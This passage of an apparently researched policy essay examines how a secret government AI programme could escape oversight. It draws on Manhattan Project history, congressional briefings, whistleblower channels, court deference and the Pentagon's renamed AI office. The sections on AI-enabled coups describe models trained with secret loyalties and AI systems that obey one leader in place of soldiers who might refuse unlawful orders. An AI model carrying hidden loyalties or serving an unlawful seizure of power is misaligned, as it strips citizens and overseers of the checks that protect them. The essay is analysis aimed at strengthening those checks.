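The last feature is a limit on how much AI may speed up the project's own research. If AI made the work 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to check it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how hard such limits are to apply. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In a secret programme, only insiders would know about such a dispute. In an emergency, officials would also be more tempted to drop this limit than any other, because automated research would be the quickest way to get further ahead.

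Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for models far more capable than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. MIRI (2025) is much more pessimistic and expects that even a single project under tight international control would most likely kill everyone. If either is right, the programme's safety would depend on its leaders' willingness to stop for a long time. A government that had started the programme to win a race would find it very hard to stop, and secrecy would spare it from explaining to the public why it had carried on.

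## Who could check the people in charge?

Even an AI that worked perfectly could do harm if a programme's leaders used it to take or keep power. So far, anyone who wanted to rule by force has needed soldiers to shoot, police to make arrests and clerks to keep the state running, and has failed if enough of them refused. In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials held President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday house and sent tanks into Moscow. Elite troops would not storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Capable AI could do many of the jobs that rulers now need soldiers, police and clerks to do.

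### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Hadshar and their colleague Lukas Finnveden studied this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought. They think AI that is more capable than people across most kinds of work could enable a very small group, or even one person, to seize power, including in an established democracy.

A head of state or a general could replace his staff with AI systems that obey only him. Soldiers judge an order individually, but thousands of copies of one model would probably all react to it in the same way. In a state programme, a few officials would decide whose instructions the models put first. If they classified that decision, the judges and legislators it affected might never hear of it.

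Another danger is that somebody trains a secret loyalty into a model. A secret programme's guards, logs and two-person approval of each change would make it harder for a lone engineer or a foreign spy to tamper with a model. They would do much less to stop the programme's own leaders, who choose the guards and control the logs.

The last risk factor is exclusive access. A small group might keep to itself an AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design, and gain power gradually before anyone saw a need to resist. A secret programme increases this risk because its purpose is to restrict access. A senator with an ordinary commercial model would be questioning officials who had a much better one, and might not know it existed.

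Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to agree in advance that AI must not help anyone seize power, and to train models to follow that rule. Independent teams would check the models for secret loyalties. Governments would buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, so that one corrupted model could not control them all. Several institutions would have access to the most capable systems.

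Auditors with clearances could work in secret, and Congress could have its own copy of a classified model. But the government could not buy from several suppliers if it had merged them. Current policy is closer to the proposal on this point, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to bring in the best models from multiple vendors.

Training models to refuse unlawful orders would probably help most, but American law now makes it risky for a supplier. After the appeals court's ruling against Anthropic, the Pentagon can treat refusals that a company trains into its model as a supply-chain risk. Whatever the courts decide, the model would still have to judge what was lawful, and officials would want it to accept their own lawyers' answer.

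### Would people still refuse?

The usual reply, much like Aschenbrenner's, is that courts, elections and officers' duty to refuse unlawful orders would prevent this. South Korea provides good recent evidence for this view. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the legislators out, but that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order. Some legislators climbed the fence to get in, and less than three hours after the declaration, the 190 legislators present voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April.

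But the vote happened only because armed men who could have stopped it held back. If Yoon had sent machines that obeyed him, the legislators could not have got into the building, even with the same constitutional rights.

Refusing an order can matter even when someone else carries it out. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line dismissed Cox. The public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor within two weeks. A president can usually find someone willing to comply, but each attempt takes time and leaves a witness. Changing an AI model's instructions would leave no such evidence unless the system kept a record that the president's staff could not erase.

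A president can also change who advises officers on the law. *US Defense Intelligence Agency chief among latest ousted officers* (Dunlop, 2025) reports that the officers dismissed that year included the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the head of the NSA and three top military lawyers. Hegseth said the president was simply choosing the leaders he wanted. Presidents may do this, and the dismissals are not evidence that anyone planned an unlawful order. But they show that officers' independence is already limited, even before AI replaces anyone.

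The reply is mostly right for now, because armies and ministries are still made up of people. A well-designed model might one day be even better than a frightened conscript at refusing to fire on a crowd. But in a secret programme, the people the model was meant to restrain would decide whether to build it that way.

### What Congress knew about the bomb

Nobody ran the Manhattan Project to seize power, so it shows how secrecy weakens ordinary checks even when the people in charge mean well.

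The War Department at first paid for the project with money Congress had voted for other Army work, but by 1944 that was no longer enough. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and Vannevar Bush told three House leaders about the bomb: Speaker Sam Rayburn, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. In June, Stimson and Bush told four senators: Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. The reporter Catie Edmondson recounts in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that one senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and instructed not to tell his staff where he was going.

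The leaders agreed to hide $800 million in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson read the floor debates in both houses and found nobody who asked about it. The few who knew could hardly check what they were told. Thomas wrote in his memoirs that he had never come across the word "fission" before the meeting.

Other members knew from their constituents that something large was going on. Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, described "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress over the cost. Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, had to ask for the money. In closed sessions he told appropriations subcommittees that the project was vital and had so far cost about $1.2 billion, but he declined to answer several other questions.

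Senator Harry Truman chaired a committee that investigated waste in the war effort. In June 1943 he asked Stimson about the huge Hanford plant at Pasco, Washington. Stimson told him it was part of a very important secret development, and Truman said he needed to hear no more. The next month Truman wrote to a former Senate colleague that the plant was meant to make an explosive for a secret weapon, so he had learned the outline from somebody. His committee later decided to visit Hanford anyway, but the War Department refused. Stimson gave him a full account only in April 1945, when Truman was president.

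Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, was more stubborn. He toured military sites at his own expense looking for waste, and wanted to know why he couldn't see Oak Ridge. In February 1945 he told Patterson and Groves that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson proposed showing him rough figures for land, roads and housing, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also suggested that congressional leaders choose a few members of "outstanding discretion and reliability" to inspect the plants. Engel and several colleagues visited Oak Ridge that spring. Groves wrote that they were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money, though Edmondson advises some caution about Groves's stories.

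Engel persisted until he got a tour, where he might have uncovered fraud or waste. But Congress had no part in deciding whether to use the bomb, and most members could not have raised the question because they did not know the bomb existed.

### The scientists' objections

The scientists knew far more than Congress, and some of them tried to influence that decision. On 11 June 1945, a committee under the physicist James Franck at the project's Chicago laboratory finished a report. It recommended demonstrating the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island, because a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make it harder to agree on international control. Franck took the report to Washington the next day but could not see Stimson. He left it with Stimson's office, but Stimson may never have read it.

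The question did reach four scientists who advised Stimson's committee on atomic policy: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence. On 16 June they reported that they could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war. The Franck Report's objection therefore got an answer on its merits, but the answer came from senior men in the project, and Franck and his colleagues had no chance to reply.

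Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt, then organised a petition to Truman. The petition, dated 17 July and signed by 70 people at Chicago, asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the surrender terms in detail and had refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, as the rules required. It passed from Compton to Groves's deputy and then to Groves, who held it until 1 August, when a messenger took it to Stimson's office. Truman was in Europe and never saw it. After the war the Army classified the petition and stopped Szilard from publishing it.

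The petitioners did not speak for all their colleagues. In July the laboratory's director had polled 150 of its scientists on how to use the weapon. Only 15 per cent wanted to use it in whatever way was most militarily effective, but the largest group, 46 per cent, wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance for Japan to surrender before full use. That wording could cover an attack on a real target. Truman might well have rejected the petition if he had read it. The failure was that Groves, whose project the petition questioned, controlled when it was forwarded.

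### The fight for civilian control

Once Hiroshima had made the project public, the scientists could appeal to voters. On 3 October 1945 Congressman Andrew May introduced a bill, written by War Department lawyers, to create a permanent atomic authority. Edwin Johnson sponsored it in the Senate. The authority would have nine part-time commissioners, whom the president could not easily remove, and a powerful administrator, who could be a serving military officer. Anyone who broke the bill's secrecy rules could go to prison for ten years.

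May held only one day of hearings at first. Szilard, the chemist Harold Urey and many younger scientists travelled to Washington to oppose the bill, gave interviews and won over newspapers and senators. The scientists feared that military officers would dominate the part-time commissioners and that the secrecy rules would cripple research. The bill stalled, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill with five full-time commissioners, none of them serving officers.

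News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while Congress was debating McMahon's bill. Members rewrote the bill's section on the "dissemination" of information as one on "control", which created the born-secret rule. They also added a committee through which the armed forces could advise the commission. Truman signed the bill as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August. It established the civilian control the scientists had sought but kept much of the secrecy they disliked.

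Secrecy had also led Congress into a mistake. Roosevelt had promised Britain cooperation in the Quebec Agreement but never showed the agreement to the Senate, so the act cut off atomic information to Britain. McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such act if senators had seen the agreement. Aschenbrenner offers the Quebec Agreement as a model for an AI alliance, but allies could hardly rely on a promise that the next Congress might break without knowing it existed.

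The act produced real oversight. It created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, that could write laws as well as investigate. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The commission also held the bombs, and in 1948 Truman refused to give them to the armed forces, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. An AI programme could copy this separation by having one agency hold the weights and another use the model. Truman's arrangement did not last, though, and the military had most of the weapons by the end of the 1950s.

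Serious abuse also occurred under civilian control. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the project and the commission that succeeded it injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without their informed consent. In April 1947 a commission official instructed staff to keep documents about human experiments secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The full story came out only in the 1990s. The Joint Committee came to promote the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

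### Oppenheimer's clearance

In 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman went ahead with one. In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. The charges included his opposition to the weapon and his past links with communists.

He asked for a hearing, which took place in private the next spring. The commission's lawyer could use classified files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not read, and the FBI had been listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with them. The hearing board found that he was loyal and had been discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against him. The commissioners agreed by four to one on 29 June 1954, a day before his contract would have expired. Henry Smyth, who had written the government's report on the bomb, dissented.

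The commissioners based their decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations and said they were not punishing him for his advice. They had some grounds, since he had admitted that during the war he lied to security officers about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But Groves had cleared him in 1943 knowing about his communist connections. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

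A scientist who loses an argument can still take part in the next one, unless he also loses his clearance. Without it, he cannot even read the papers he needs to show that he was right. Managers in a secret AI programme would have the power to take away any researcher's clearance, and the other researchers would know it.

### What Congress can learn now

Congress has much stronger rights to information than it had in 1944. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119*, the Defense Department must report on its special access programmes by 1 March each year, and must notify the defence committees (the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both houses and their defence subcommittees) at least 30 days before starting a new one. The U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* covers programmes with somewhat lighter restrictions. It also bars the defence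 secretary and the director of national intelligence from limiting these committees' access to classified programmes within their jurisdiction.

The main gap is a waiver in the U.S. Code's *Special access programs* section. If the defence secretary decides that including certain details in a report would harm national security, he can limit them to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. That is about a dozen people at most, not many more than the seven who knew about the bomb. They would at least hear about a programme before it began, whereas Rayburn heard about the Manhattan Project after 20 months of full-scale work.

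If the programme belongs to the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, a separate section of the U.S. Code lets the agency's head waive the 30-day notice rule, though he must still inform the committee leaders. A secret programme might plausibly start in the weapons laboratories because they have supercomputers and AI researchers.

If the NSA or the CIA ran the programme, the House and Senate intelligence committees would oversee it. Congress created them in the 1970s after investigators exposed illegal spying on Americans. The president must keep them informed of intelligence activities, but for the most sensitive covert actions he may tell only the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of both parties in each house and on each committee.

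When only a few legislators are briefed on a secret programme, they may be unable to get the expert help they need to judge it. Senator Jay Rockefeller was one of the few briefed on the NSA's warrantless surveillance. In July 2003 he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that he felt unable to evaluate the programme because he could not consult his staff. The public learned of the surveillance from a newspaper in 2005. A legislator trying to judge whether a model had a secret loyalty would need technical help much more than Rockefeller did.

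### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

An inspector general investigates an agency from inside it and reports to both its head and Congress. Inspectors general can have high clearances and large staffs, which few legislators can match. But the defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from examining sensitive operations or intelligence matters if he gives Congress his reasons. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 at once, including the Pentagon's, without the 30 days' notice to Congress that the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

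Cleared staff who see wrongdoing may take an "urgent concern" to the intelligence agencies' inspector general and then to Congress. An intelligence employee filed one such complaint on 21 May 2025 about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. It alleged that somebody had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons, and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime. Bertrand (2026) reported in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* that the acting inspector general found the first allegation not credible and could not assess the second.

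The employee then chose to go directly to Congress. The law allows this, but the employee first needed instructions from Gabbard's own office on how to send the complaint securely. The inspector general's office asked for those instructions at least monthly from June. Gabbard gave final approval on 30 January 2026. The Gang of Eight saw the complaint in the first days of February, more than eight months after the employee filed it and just after the press revealed that it existed.

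CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* (2026) attributes the delay to disputes over classification, a government shutdown and staff changes. Gabbard said she had not known about the problem until December. The Republican chair of the House committee thought the complaint baseless, while its senior Democrat still had concerns about the contents and the delay. Even if the complaint was weak, legislators could not judge it for themselves during those eight months, because the office of the person it concerned controlled its route to Congress. In a fast-moving AI programme, a warning delayed by eight months might concern a model that its developers had already replaced.

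Whistleblowers have some legal protection against reprisals, but intelligence staff cannot sue to enforce it, so they generally have to seek it from inspectors general. Curlee argues in *What They Want to Hear* (2026) that intelligence staff are learning from recent dismissals and revoked clearances to keep quiet.

### Judges and secrets

Courts offer little help to somebody who loses a security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board that reviews dismissals of federal employees could not reconsider the reasons for denying a clearance. Judges have mostly taken the same approach. They may check whether an agency followed its own procedures, but rarely whether its security judgement was right.

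The government can also withhold evidence. In 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to hand over the accident report, saying it contained military secrets. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted that claim without reading the report. The report became public decades later. It described an engine fire and poor maintenance, and revealed nothing important about the equipment.

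Many cases never get that far, because people cannot prove that a secret programme has affected them. In February 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to NSA surveillance brought by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups, because they could only speculate that the agency was collecting their messages. Snowden's disclosures began less than four months later. Judge Lin could overrule the Pentagon in the Anthropic case partly because the company knew what officials had done to it.

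### The Pentagon's AI office

Where outside checks are weak, more depends on the executive branch's own rules. The June memorandum, NSPM-11, forbids the use of AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor free speech, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for obeying the law. It also states that it gives nobody a right enforceable in court. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, objects that the memorandum cancelled a Biden-era framework that banned certain uses of AI and required extra scrutiny of others, and finds no comparable protections in the new text. The White House did order officials to write a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days. Some of the protections may return in that policy, but it may not be made public.

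To hold a commander accountable, people need to know who is in command. In November 2026 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs Palantir's Maven system, became the Super Intelligence Office under Trump's order to replace "AI" with "SI" in government language. An earlier CDAO leadership page listed at least nine people, including the directors of Maven and of the department's main data platform. By 24 November the new site listed only the office's head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy, Andy Mapes.

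*Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven or describe the other senior posts. An anonymous source told Vincent that the Army colonel who became Maven's director in the summer no longer held the job, and suggested that several senior posts were empty. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, said that every new team may reorganise but that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail".

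The department says the new name does not change the office's work. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reported that the office's programmes, contracts and partnerships continue as before, and that its websites and systems would change over the following weeks. The department has not publicly explained why it removed the names. The site may be unfinished, and leaving names off a web page is much less secretive than classifying a programme. It is still a step towards secrecy, as is the administration's decision not to publish its framework for vetting models. Congress can demand the names, but the soldiers who rely on Maven and the public on whose behalf they use it have to wait for the Pentagon to release them.
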